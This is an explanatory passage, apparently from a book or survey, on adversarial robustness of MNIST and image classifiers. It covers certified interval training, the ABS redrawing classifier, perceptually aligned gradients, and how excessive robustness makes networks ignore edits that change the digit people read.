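The obvious response is to include more distances in the training objective. The trainer could attack each digit three times, within an L∞, an L2 and an L0 budget, and update the weights on the version with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues regarded training against several attackers as a more thorough way to approximate the inner maximum.

This has at least two drawbacks. Training takes more computation, because three attacks of 40 steps take about three times as long as one. It can also reduce robustness in each separate distance. An attacker who can choose among three budgets can do at least as much damage as one limited to one of them, so the lowest worst-case loss that a network of a given size can reach is at least as high for the combination as for the hardest single distance, and it may well be higher. On MNIST, defending against faint changes to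 every pixel could conflict with defending against a few bright specks. Thresholds protect against the faint changes, but the network that relied on them was more vulnerable to specks than a network with no defence. A network trained against both would need some other way to tell specks from ink, such as checking whether neighbouring pixels form a stroke.

The three networks in the table are far from that goal. A digit counts as safe only if no attack succeeds within any of the three budgets, so a network's combined accuracy cannot exceed its lowest figure in the table. That limit is 0 percent for both the standard CNN and the adversarially trained one, and 3 percent for the one that rounds.

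### Training for a proof

Adversarial training also doesn't guarantee protection against changes within the distance used in training. PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because a better attack might find a higher one. Certified training uses an upper bound that no attack within that distance can exceed.

The simplest way to get such a bound is interval bound propagation. It replaces each pixel's brightness with the range of values that the attacker can give it, and computes the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. Take a unit with two inputs, a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, that computes max(0, 2a − b). Without an attack its output is 0.8. With a budget of 0.1, a lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.3 and 0.5. The output is lowest when a is as small and b as large as possible, and highest in the opposite case:

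- lowest: 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5
- highest: 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1

In general, the range extends above and below the clean value by the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which here is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. If the budget were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the weighted sum would range from −0.1 to 1.7, and replacing negative values with zero would give an output between 0 and 1.7. The next layer takes these ranges as its inputs.

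At the last layer, the method compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of every other class. If "7" scores at least 6 and no other class can score more than 5, the label must stay "7". If "2" could score as high as 7, the method can't prove that the label will stay the same, although the network may still be robust on that digit.

The bounds are often far too wide because the method treats all units as independent. Suppose a second unit is an exact copy of the first and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but if both units range from 0.5 to 1.1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.6 to 0.6. These errors grow from layer to layer.

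Certified training computes the cross-entropy loss as if the correct class had its lowest score within the bounds and every other class its highest, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. This pushes the network towards weights that keep the ranges narrow. The budget usually starts at zero and rises gradually, because the ranges would otherwise be too wide at first for the network to learn. After training, a separate program called a verifier tries to prove each test digit safe, using tighter bounds and dividing hard cases into smaller ones. Exact verification is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so researchers set a time limit for each digit. Certified accuracy is the share of test digits that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves safe within that limit.

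When used in training, tighter bounds have generally produced worse networks than plain intervals, which researchers attribute to a loss that is less smooth and harder to minimise. Mixing the interval loss with an attack has been more successful. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer CNN adversarially and then used it as a teacher for a second network of the same design. The second network's loss combines the interval loss with a term that compares its probabilities on an attacked digit with the teacher's probabilities on the clean digit. The teacher's probabilities set a modest target. If the teacher gives "7" a probability of 95 percent and "2" a probability of 5 percent, the ideal lead for "7" is ln 19, or 2.9 points, whereas ordinary adversarial training keeps rewarding a larger lead without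 limit.

At an L∞ budget of 0.1, this method reached a certified accuracy of 98.53 percent, with 99.25 percent on clean digits. These are its results at 0.3:

| Network, L∞ budget 0.3 | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, adversarially trained | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| Student, with interval loss | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |

Melis and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten digits, and it finished none of them, so the teacher's certified accuracy of about 0 percent does not show that it is easy to fool. For the student, the attack and the proof together put the true robust accuracy between 93.98 and 94.64 percent, leaving only 66 of the 10,000 test digits undecided. The student is also proven robust on more digits than the 2017 network labelled correctly under the best attack in the public challenge. In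 exchange, it makes about twice as many errors on clean digits as its teacher.

Plain interval training does just as well at the larger budget. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, ran an automated search over its settings, such as the length of each training phase and the weight given to clean digits. With the tuned settings, it reached a certified accuracy of 94.00 percent at 0.3, with 98.52 percent on clean digits. Its lead over Melis and colleagues' method is two test digits, and Kaulen and colleagues disregard differences of up to half a percentage point because repeated training runs vary by that much. A well-known version of interval training from 2021 had already reached 93.10 percent. Since every method they tuned gave nearly the same results, Kaulen and colleagues think certified training based on intervals has probably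 reached its limit on this benchmark.

These figures may be slightly too high because Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings by performance on the test digits, a common practice that they call clearly problematic. When they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 using separate images to choose the settings, the results were almost always worse. They did not repeat it on MNIST, where there is less room for the results to differ.

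The certificates also share the main limitation of adversarial training, because they hold only for the distance measure they were computed in. An L2 change of 0.3 cannot change any pixel by more than 0.3, so a certificate at L∞ 0.3 also covers L2 changes up to that size. But even the undefended CNN of Schott and colleagues typically made an error only after an L2 change of 1.1. The certificate also does not rule out that turning a single background pixel from black to white could change the label.

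## Is a classifier harder to fool when it relies on features people use?

A classifier that gave every possible image the same label people give it would have no adversarial examples, because any change that altered its label would also alter the label people give. According to the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, robustness really means that a model's decision boundaries lie where people's do.

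No classifier agrees with people on every image, so researchers have tested a weaker claim, that a classifier is harder to fool the more it relies on the features people use. One test is the size of the smallest change that fools it. Another is whether that change makes sense to a person, as when an attacker closes the top of a 4 and the classifier labels it "9". A network can do well on the first test and badly on the second, if fooling it takes a large change that still looks like random specks. Changing a few pixels can also make some 4s look like 9s to people, and a classifier that worked as people do would change its label too, so needing a large change is not always a sign of human-like vision.

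### Classifying a digit by redrawing it

Analysis by synthesis (ABS), a classifier that Schott and colleagues designed in 2018, does best on both tests on MNIST. It learns what 7s look like, whereas an ordinary CNN learns what separates 7s from other digits. ABS consists of ten generative models, one per digit, each trained only on images of that digit. Each model is a variational autoencoder, with one network (the encoder) that compresses an image into eight numbers and another (the decoder) that turns those numbers back into an image. The numbers might capture, for example, the slant of a 7 or the length of its bar. The decoder for "7" should draw something like a 7 whatever values the numbers take.

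To label an image, ABS tries to redraw it as each of the ten digits:

1. For each digit, it tries 8,000 random settings of the eight numbers and keeps the one with the best score.
2. It improves that setting with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. It compares the ten final scores and chooses the digit with the highest.

Apart from a constant, the score of class c for an image x is

s_c(x) = max_z [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − D(z) ].

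Here G_c(z) is the image that the decoder for class c draws from the setting z, and σ is a fixed number. The first term penalises differences between the drawing and the image. The second penalises settings far from the typical range, so that the decoder for 7s, for example, can't match the image by drawing a very unusual 7. The score approximates the logarithm of the image's likelihood, which is how probable the image would be if the writer had meant a c. If all ten digits are equally common, Bayes' rule implies that the digit with the highest likelihood is also the most probable label.

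The encoder could find a setting much faster than this search, but it is a neural network that small perturbations can fool, so Schott and colleagues used it only in training. Several earlier defences also used a generative model, to replace the attacked image with a similar one. They failed because they then passed the new image to an ordinary classifier, which was as easy to fool as before.

### Why the scores change gradually

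A tiny change to an image can sharply change a CNN's score for a class, depending on the network's weights. In ABS, the score depends on the distance between the image and a drawing, and that distance can't change by more than the image moves.

Suppose the best "7" that ABS can draw is at an L2 distance of 3 from the image and the best "2" at a distance of 6. Ignore the penalty D for the moment. After a perturbation of length 1, the same "7" is at most 4 away, and every possible "2" is still at least 5 away, so the label stays "7". The two distances can only become equal once the perturbation has a length of 1.5. In general, if a is the distance to the best drawing of the correct digit and d the distance to the best drawing of any other, no perturbation shorter than

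(d − a) / 2

can change the label. Schott and colleagues' full formula includes the penalty and assumes that the wrong digit incurs the smallest penalty possible, which makes the guarantee more cautious.

The guaranteed L2 distance averaged 0.69 over the MNIST test digits. Schott and colleagues compare this with an average of 0.48 that Hein and Andriushchenko reached in 2017 by a special form of training. The median guarantee in L∞ was only 0.06.

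These guarantees are weaker than certificates from interval bounds because they assume that the search finds the best possible drawing of every wrong digit. If the search missed a "2" at a distance of 5 in the example, the label would be safe only up to a length of 1, not 1.5. Schott and colleagues think such misses are small because the search is smooth and covers only eight numbers. The average guarantee of 0.69 is also below the median distance of 1.1 at which attacks fool a standard CNN, so it does not prove that ABS is more robust than the CNN, and the evidence for that comes from attacks instead.

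### What it takes to fool it

The next table gives the results of the strongest combination of attacks on three classifiers: ABS, a version of ABS that first rounds each pixel to black or white, and one that gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Each cell shows the median adversarial distance and then the robust accuracy at a fixed budget.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L2 median / accuracy at 1.5 | L0 median / accuracy at 12 pixels | L∞ median / accuracy at 0.3 |
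|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 / 80% | 22 / 78% | 0.23 / 8% |
| ABS with rounding | 99.0% | 1.3 / 39% | 36 / 82% | 0.44 / 77% |
| Nearest training image | 96.9% | 1.5 / 53% | 10 / 34% | 0.19 / 22% |

Fooling ABS takes perturbations about twice as large in L2 norm as fooling the standard CNN, and more than twice as many changed pixels, even though ABS was not trained on any attacked images.

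Like ABS, the nearest-image classifier bases its decisions on distances to digits, but it has no model of strokes or loops. The median L2 distance needed to fool it is 1.5, which is larger than the standard CNN's and slightly larger than that of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially. Part of ABS's L2 robustness therefore probably comes from scores that change gradually, whatever features they are based on. The further increase to 2.3 with ABS is better evidence that a learned model of each digit helps, as is the increase from 10 to 22 in the number of pixels an attack must change.

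ABS does well on the second test too. Schott and colleagues showed the smallest L2 changes they had found for a random selection of digits. The changes were almost invisible for the standard CNN but clearly visible for ABS, where many of the altered images looked halfway between the original digit and the one ABS classified them as.

The formula for the score explains why. If the best drawings hardly change, a small perturbation r changes the lead of "2" over "7" by

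r · (G_2 − G_7) / σ²,

where the dot means multiplying pixel by pixel and adding up. To use a short perturbation well, an attacker has to brighten the pixels where only the drawn 2 has ink and darken those where only the drawn 7 has it. The result is a blend of the two digits. No comparable rule governs a CNN, whose steepest direction can be any pattern that its weights happen to favour.

ABS also handled meaningless images better. In Schott and colleagues' test that starts from noise, both the standard CNN and the adversarially trained network gave high confidence to unrecognisable images. ABS did not give high confidence to images far from real digits.

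### Its weak points

At an L∞ budget of 0.3, ABS labelled only 8 percent of the digits correctly. That budget allows an L2 change of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, more than three times the size of change that typically fools ABS. People can still read most digits after a change of 0.3 per pixel, so ABS also differs from human vision here. Rounding the pixels raises accuracy to 77 percent but cuts the median L2 distance needed to fool ABS almost in half. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* points out that the rounding version also works only on greyscale images.

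ABS is slow because it compares each image with 80,000 random drawings and then runs 500 steps of gradient descent, 50 for each digit. A problem with 1,000 classes would need 1,000 generative models and 100 times as much computation. ABS also doesn't carry over easily to photographs. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, it reached 54 percent accuracy, while standard networks reach about 95 percent.

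The evidence that ABS is robust is less solid than the evidence for the network in the public MNIST challenge. Schott and colleagues could not compute exact gradients through the search, which they acknowledge might give ABS an unfair advantage. They estimated the gradients numerically and also designed an attack for ABS. The attack finds the wrong digit with the highest score, moves the image one percent of the way towards the drawing of that digit, and repeats until the label changes. It needed a median L2 distance of 2.7, compared with 2.6 for the Boundary Attack and 2.4 for DeepFool with estimated gradients. Because three such different methods gave similar distances, it is less likely that much smaller changes would fool ABS.

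Schott and colleagues released the trained ABS model and invited others to attack it, but it seems to have received little independent testing. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), a later comparison of MNIST defences, takes its ABS figures directly from the original paper and describes them as upper bounds on the model's robustness.

### Gradients that look like strokes

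Adversarially trained networks give a different kind of evidence because they aren't designed to model digits. Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss as an image in which each pixel's colour shows how strongly that pixel affects the loss. The image looked like noise for standard networks, but for adversarially trained networks it followed the edges and strokes that people find important, on both MNIST and photographs. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

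Tsipras and colleagues then ran PGD with a much larger budget than in training. Attacks on standard networks produced images that still looked like noisy copies of the originals, while attacks on the robust networks often produced images that looked like members of another class. Blending an original with its attacked version gave a plausible sequence of images in between. Their explanation is that people ignore small changes to pixels, so a network trained to ignore them too has to rely on features closer to the ones people use. They call these experiments exploratory.

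Networks can also have perceptually aligned gradients without being trained on attacked images. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers.

On MNIST, however, the gradient may resemble the digit partly for a simpler reason. The thresholds that Mądry and colleagues found in their adversarially trained networks make the gradient zero at black background pixels, so any remaining gradient has to lie on the ink. A picture of the gradient would then trace the digit even if the network used nothing a person would call a stroke. This cannot explain the results on photographs.

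The same doubt applies to the best-known altered digits from an adversarially trained network. Mądry and colleagues attacked their network with PGD and an L2 budget of around 4, which is enough to turn sixteen white pixels black. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, the attack deleted part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, and the middle left of an 8 to make a 3, though some specks that mean nothing to a person remained. The essay presents the deletions as a sign that the network recognises the same digits as people do, but cautions that the problem is not solved.

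All the meaningful changes in that description remove ink, as one would expect from a gradient attack that gets no signal from the background. More importantly, the Boundary Attack found much smaller changes that fool the network, and Schott and colleagues judged the smallest changes to be visible but to make little sense. The network therefore passes the second test under PGD but fails it under a stronger attack. An altered digit that looks meaningful is good evidence of human-like features only if no smaller, meaningless change would also have fooled the network.

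### Letting people decide between models

Schott and colleagues judged the altered digits by looking at them. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) asked 30 people to judge images on which two models disagreed. A person cannot agree with both models, so each image counts against at least one of them. The method also does not assume that a small change leaves the true label intact, because people label the images afterwards.

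Suppose the goal is an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3. Each model had a separate yes-or-no output for every digit, so several digits or none could get a high probability. Golan and colleagues scored an image by the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for "7", one minus A's probability for "3", B's probability for "3", and one minus B's probability for "7". If A gives 0.9 to "7" and 0.1 to "3", while B gives 0.8 to "3" and 0.05 to "7", the four numbers are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, so the score is 0.8. They started from random noise, followed the gradient to raise this score, and kept only images that scored at least 0.75.

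They did this for all 36 pairs of nine MNIST models, chose 20 images per pair, and added 100 ordinary test digits. For each of the 820 images, participants rated the probability that each digit was present. The researchers then calculated how closely each model's probabilities correlated with these ratings.

ABS predicted the ratings best. When the search used ABS and an ordinary classifier, the image was almost always a recognisable digit, and ABS classified it correctly. When it used two ordinary classifiers, the image usually meant nothing to people, although one network classified it with high confidence as, for example, a 7 and the other as a 3. Training one of these networks on a variety of images without digits did not prevent this. Having a separate model for each digit does not explain why ABS did better, since ten separate CNNs did no better than one.

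This supports a link between robustness and human-like judgement, since ABS is also unusually robust to L2 and L0 attacks. The results for adversarial training support the link less clearly. A network trained against L2 attacks came fourth, but one trained against L∞ attacks did significantly worse than the top four.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions about features. The second-place method uses no deep network. It puts a small bell curve around every training image of a digit and adds the curves up, so it measures little more than closeness to known examples. Its success suggests that the experiment mainly rewarded models that find no digits in noise, which a model can do without using loops or strokes. The same method came last on CIFAR-10, where closeness in pixels is only weakly related to what a photograph shows.

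ABS was the most human-like of the nine models on strange images, but it was worse than the ordinary classifiers at predicting how people rated the 100 ordinary digits. Over the whole set, the average ratings of the other participants predicted a participant's ratings significantly better than any model did.

### Large perturbations in the wrong places

*Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023), the largest study to combine the two tests, attacked 283 networks that classify ImageNet photographs. It used 1,000 images on which people had marked the parts that mattered for recognition, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. For each network, it measured the average L2 length of the perturbation that fooled the network. It also measured how well the most heavily altered pixels matched the parts people had marked, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

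Across most networks, those that needed larger perturbations to fool them had perturbations that matched the human maps less well. This is the opposite of what we would expect if human-like features made a network hard to fool. As accuracy rose, perturbation length increased (a correlation of 0.70), but the match with the human maps fell (a correlation of −0.53). The most accurate network, at 89.6 percent, had a match of −0.15, so its perturbations tended to fall outside the parts that people use. A network with 79.0 percent accuracy had a match of 0.38.

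The attack used only three steps of PGD for each budget it tried, whereas attacks on digit networks often use 40 or more. Some of the accurate networks' apparent robustness could therefore come from gradients that are harder to follow. Linsley and colleagues did find a similar pattern with L∞ attacks and, in a very small test, with the much slower Carlini–Wagner attack. Their second measure records only where a perturbation falls, so noise on a monkey's face would count as a good match even if it did not make the monkey look like any other animal.

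They then changed the features directly with a method called the neural harmonizer, which adds a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the network's gradient and the human maps. Networks trained this way generally needed larger perturbations to fool them, and the attacks on them matched the human maps better than those on any other network. The better match was almost guaranteed, since PGD follows the gradient and the training had fitted the gradient to the maps. The larger perturbations are more informative, because no term in the loss rewarded them. A harmonized ResNet-50 needed perturbations with an average length of 14.7, compared with 24.0 for one trained adversarially, but it was 14 percent more accurate. Pushing a network towards human features therefore seems to make it harder to fool, even though human-like features and robustness do not go together across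 networks trained in other ways.

### Does alignment cause robustness?

Aligned gradients could be a cause of robustness, a consequence of it, or a by-product of something else that produces both. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tried to separate these by training networks to have aligned gradients without ever showing them an attacked image. Their loss was

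J(θ, x, y) + λ Σ_k [1 − cos(∇ₓf_k(x), g_k(x))].

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. In the second, f_k is the network's score for class k, and g_k(x) is the direction in which a person would supposedly change the image to make it look more like class k. The cosine is 1 when the gradient of f_k points in the same direction as g_k(x), so the term is smallest when this is true for every class. λ sets the weight of the second term.

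Nobody knows the ideal directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. The simplest pointed from the training image towards one arbitrary image of class k, or towards the average of all images of that class. The most elaborate came from a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to remove noise from images. Such a model estimates how to make an image more probable, either in general or as a member of class k. By Bayes' rule, the difference between those two directions makes the image look more like class k in particular:

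∇ₓ log p(k | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | k) − ∇ₓ log p(x).

The results below are for a ResNet-18, a type of CNN, on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack provided the attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L2 budget 0.5 | L∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
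| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Training for aligned gradients made the network far more robust but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 12 to 15 percentage points. Raising λ made the altered images look more like their target classes and made the network harder to fool. On STL, which has only 5,000 training photographs, the diffusion version even outperformed adversarial training, with 66 percent accuracy under L2 attack compared with 46 percent. These results are the most direct evidence that alignment can produce robustness.

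This is weaker evidence that the gain comes from human features. A person would be unlikely to turn a truck into a ship by moving it towards one arbitrary photograph of a ship, yet that direction accounts for most of the gain in L2. Perhaps any smooth and consistent set of directions would help, because it prevents the network from relying on a different fragile pattern around each image. The diffusion directions added another 8 to 9 percentage points, which may be a fairer estimate of what more realistic directions contribute.

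Smaller gradients could also produce both robustness and alignment. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) penalised large gradients while training digit classifiers, without using human maps or target directions. The gradients became more human-looking, and attacked digits began to resemble the attacker's target class. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) suggests how this might work. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness. A linear classifier gives the same score whether their weights are 1 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.5, but the first pair has a length of 1 and the second a length of 0.71. A penalty on length therefore spreads the weight evenly over a stroke, where an ordinary network might pick out scattered pixels. Even weights look more like a stroke and are harder to exploit with a short perturbation.

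### Where alignment and robustness come apart

A network can rely on the features people use and still be easy to fool. For each photograph, Menn and colleagues computed perturbations on 270 standard ImageNet networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network, and averaged all 2,700. A single perturbation looked like noise, but the average showed a recognisable outline of the object, usually as a negative that would reduce the object's contrast. People who saw only these averages chose the right class from 20 options 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent expected from guessing.

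Applied alone, the part of the averaged perturbation that covered the object cut the accuracy of four test networks from 81.8 percent to between 32 and 37 percent. The part that covered the background left accuracy between 61 and 69 percent, although the background was the larger area. These networks evidently depend considerably on the object's shape, yet they are still easy to fool. The experiment shows that a perturbation that looks like noise may be targeting features people use. It does not show how much of any single perturbation consists of such features, because averaging keeps what the perturbations have in common and cancels the rest.

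To be harder to fool, a network that relies on a feature people use must also measure it reliably. A digit classifier might decide whether an image is a 9 entirely by whether it contains a closed loop, but detect the loop with filters whose output a faint pattern can change. Schott and colleagues addressed this problem in ABS by replacing the encoder with a search.

A classifier can also be robust without relying on the features people use. Rounding pixels to black or white protects most digits from L∞ attacks without any knowledge of digits, and the objective in certified training contains no information about what people look at. Both methods rely on a mathematical description of the changes an attacker is allowed to make, which only partly matches the changes people ignore.

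Too much robustness can make a classifier's judgments less like people's. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) distinguishes weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which differ in how they affect accuracy and how well the gradients match human perception. An excessively robust digit classifier would give an image the same label even after a change had turned it into a different digit.

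## Can a digit classifier be made too robust?

An adversarial example changes a network's label while people still read the same digit. An attacker can also do the reverse, editing a 3 until people read it as a 5 while the network still labels it "3". Such an image is called an invariance-based adversarial example. Training a network to ignore larger changes can make it more prone to this error.

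### Changes that the network ignores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced the term and put no limit on the size of the change. They built a network that discards no information, so they could run it backwards from its last layer to the image. On MNIST, the label depended only on ten of the numbers in the last layer, the class scores. They combined the ten scores of one digit with all the other numbers from a second digit and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second digit but had exactly the scores of the first.

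They partly blame the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. If the bar of a 7 were enough to identify every 7 in the training set, training would do little to make a network use the stem too.

With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace an 8 with an ordinary image of another digit that the network mislabels "8". In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) therefore limited the size of the change. Under their definition, the edited image must lie within ε of the original, the network must give both the same label, and people must read the edited image as a different digit, so making it unreadable does not count.

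### When the budget is larger than the change that matters

For a digit x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people read a different digit. If a network labels x correctly and is robust at a budget larger than ε*(x), it must give the edited digit the old label, which is now wrong.

A smaller budget avoids this error but allows ordinary adversarial examples. Suppose that turning nine black pixels white closes the top of a 4, so that people read a 9. That edit has an L2 length of 3. Changing every pixel by 0.12 has a length of 3.36, and people still read a 4. A network that is robust up to 3.36 keeps the label "4" after either change, so it mislabels the 9. A network robust only up to 2.9 can label the 9 correctly, but the faint change to every pixel may fool it, so no L2 budget guarantees the right answer in both cases.

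The obvious remedy is a distance that matches human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Anyone who had one could store a single example of each digit and give a new image the label of the nearest example, which would always be correct because the distance is aligned. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define an aligned distance as 0 between two images with the same label and 1 otherwise.

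The lemma defines an aligned distance very strictly. Such a distance would have to put a thin, slanted 7 closer to every other 7 than to any 1. Robust training only needs the distance to be right for images close to each training digit, and the lemma does not show that meeting this weaker requirement is equally hard. But the usual distances fail even this requirement at budgets common on MNIST.

### Editing digits until people read something else

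To show this, Tramèr and colleagues made small edits to 100 random test digits. They did not use any network's predictions to find the edits, so they could test many networks on the same images and collect human labels only once. For the L0 distance, the search works as follows on an 8:

1. Take training digits of every other class, and rotate, shift, stretch and resize them slightly. Find the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, which might be a 3.
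2. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5 and group them into clusters.
3. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates.
4. Use a generative network to estimate how plausible each candidate is as a digit, and choose one on that basis.

In the paper's example, one of the three clusters was enough to turn the 8 into a 3. Dropping unnecessary clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average.

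For L∞, they chose a suitable target, such as a 7 or a 4 for an original 1, and moved every pixel towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An edit counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the people who saw it agreed on a digit other than the original. The labels were unanimous for 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

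| Edit | Images for which people's label changed |
|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful L0 edits changed a median of 25 pixels, or about 3 percent of the image.

The 55 percent is probably too high for the 70 percent rule. The paper says that people agreed on the original label for 34 images and reached no agreement on 18. With 55 successes, that would make 107 images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, gives 48 successes in its text, which brings the total to 100. For the automated edits at L∞ 0.3, it gives 14 instead of 21. The higher figures probably count every image whose most common answer changed, whether or not 70 percent agreed.

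Even so, the results imply a ceiling on how robust a digit classifier should be. If changing each pixel by at most 0.3 can turn 26 percent of digits into different ones, a classifier that agreed with people would change its label on those digits, and each change would count as a failure. Its robust accuracy could be no higher than 74 percent. The best certified networks reach about 94 percent, which is well above this ceiling, although the ceiling is only a rough estimate based on 50 handmade edits. For changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 12 percent.

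### How networks label the edited digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested an undefended CNN and five defended models on the edits that had changed people's labels. ABS is the classifier that tries to redraw an image as each digit. The table shows how often each model agreed with people's new label:

| Model | L0 edits | L∞ 0.3 | L∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CNN | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
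| Adversarially trained, L∞ 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| ABS with rounding | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Defence designed for L0 | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

All six agreed with people on 99 percent of unaltered digits. Some edits are larger than a given defence was meant to withstand, so not every error in the table contradicts the robustness claimed for a defence.

The two zeros have a simple explanation. At a budget of 0.3, a new stroke on the black background can be no brighter than dark grey, and rounding turns it black again. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) show pairs of images that people read as different digits, such as a 1 and a 4, but that become identical after rounding. No classifier that works on the rounded images can tell them apart. The thresholds in the first layer of Mądry and colleagues' network probably have the same effect.

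The comparison with the undefended CNN is less reliable. The 2019 version reports the same L0 figures for the five defended models but only 54 percent for its undefended baseline, slightly below the figures for ABS and the L∞-trained network. So whether those two do worse than an undefended network depends on which undefended network is used. The L∞ 0.3 column is also based on only about 21 images.

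Tramèr and colleagues avoided both problems of comparing unlike models by training one network design adversarially at L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people on the edited digits fell as the budget rose. Even budgets below 0.1 reduced it, so training at a cautious budget does not prevent the loss of agreement. A network trained at 0.2 labelled only 6 percent of digits correctly under PGD at 0.3, so its robustness hardly extended beyond its training budget. Yet it missed label-changing edits of 0.3 and 0.4 more often than an undefended network did.

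A network with mathematically proven robustness can also be too robust. Tramèr and colleagues tested a 2019 network with a certified accuracy of 87 percent at an L∞ budget of 0.4. It agreed with people only 12 percent of the time on the 50 handmade edits at that budget. On all 100 automated edits, including those that had not changed people's labels, the paper reports 60 percent agreement in its introduction and 63 percent in its results.

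The network was very consistent, even though these figures look like guessing. It gave 96 percent of the automated edits their original label. A network that never changed its label would agree with people on exactly the images that people still read as before, which are 63 percent of the automated edits and 12 percent of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the label stays the same. For most of the handmade edits, the label should have changed.

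### Comparing 25 pixels with nine and 36

It takes a median of nine changed pixels to fool the standard CNN of Schott and colleagues, compared with 25 for people and 36 for the version of ABS that rounds pixels. This suggests that the CNN reacts to changes too small to matter to people, and that ABS with rounding sometimes ignores changes large enough to turn one digit into another.

The three numbers are not strictly comparable, though. Schott and colleagues took their medians over all test images and counted a failed attack as infinitely large, while the 25 is a median over successful edits only. Counting failed edits the same way would put the median for people close to the largest successful edit if 55 of 100 edits succeeded, and would make it infinite if 48 did. All three numbers also depend on how well someone searched. A better attack might fool ABS with fewer than 36 pixels, and a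 more skilful editor might change what people read with fewer than 25.

The table shows that ABS with rounding agreed with people on 47 percent of the successful L0 edits. This is better evidence about the model because it comes from the same images that people labelled.

### Features that are too robust

A network can ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still do well on ordinary test digits, partly because MNIST contains few images that would expose the problem. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an unlimited supply of centred, nearly black-and-white digits might never include the grey, edited digits they made.

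A network also needs some pattern that survives large perturbations and still predicts the label. Tramèr and colleagues call such patterns overly robust features. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This count shouldn't help much in identifying an 8, since people can write any digit with a thick or thin pen. In MNIST, however, it predicts 8s fairly well, and it withstands L∞ changes of 0.4.

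They built an artificial problem to show how training comes to prefer such a feature. The true class is +1 or −1. One feature, x₁, is +0.5 or −0.5 and always has the same sign as the class. Another, x₂, is +1 or −1 and matches the class perhaps 50.5 percent of the time in the world at large. The makers of the dataset remove unusual cases, and x₂ matches the class in 99 percent of those that remain.

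Suppose we train a classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.6 per feature. An attacker can move x₁ from +0.5 to −0.1, so a classifier that uses x₁ always fails. The same attack moves x₂ only from +1 to +0.4, so a classifier that uses x₂ keeps its 99 percent accuracy. Robust training therefore selects x₂. But x₁ defines the true class, so an attacker who reverses its sign changes the true class without changing the classifier's label. Accuracy on the test set doesn't reveal this problem, because the test set went through the same cleaning.

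An overly robust feature stays the same even when the digit itself has changed. It is the opposite of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, which a tiny change can reverse.

### Training against both kinds of error

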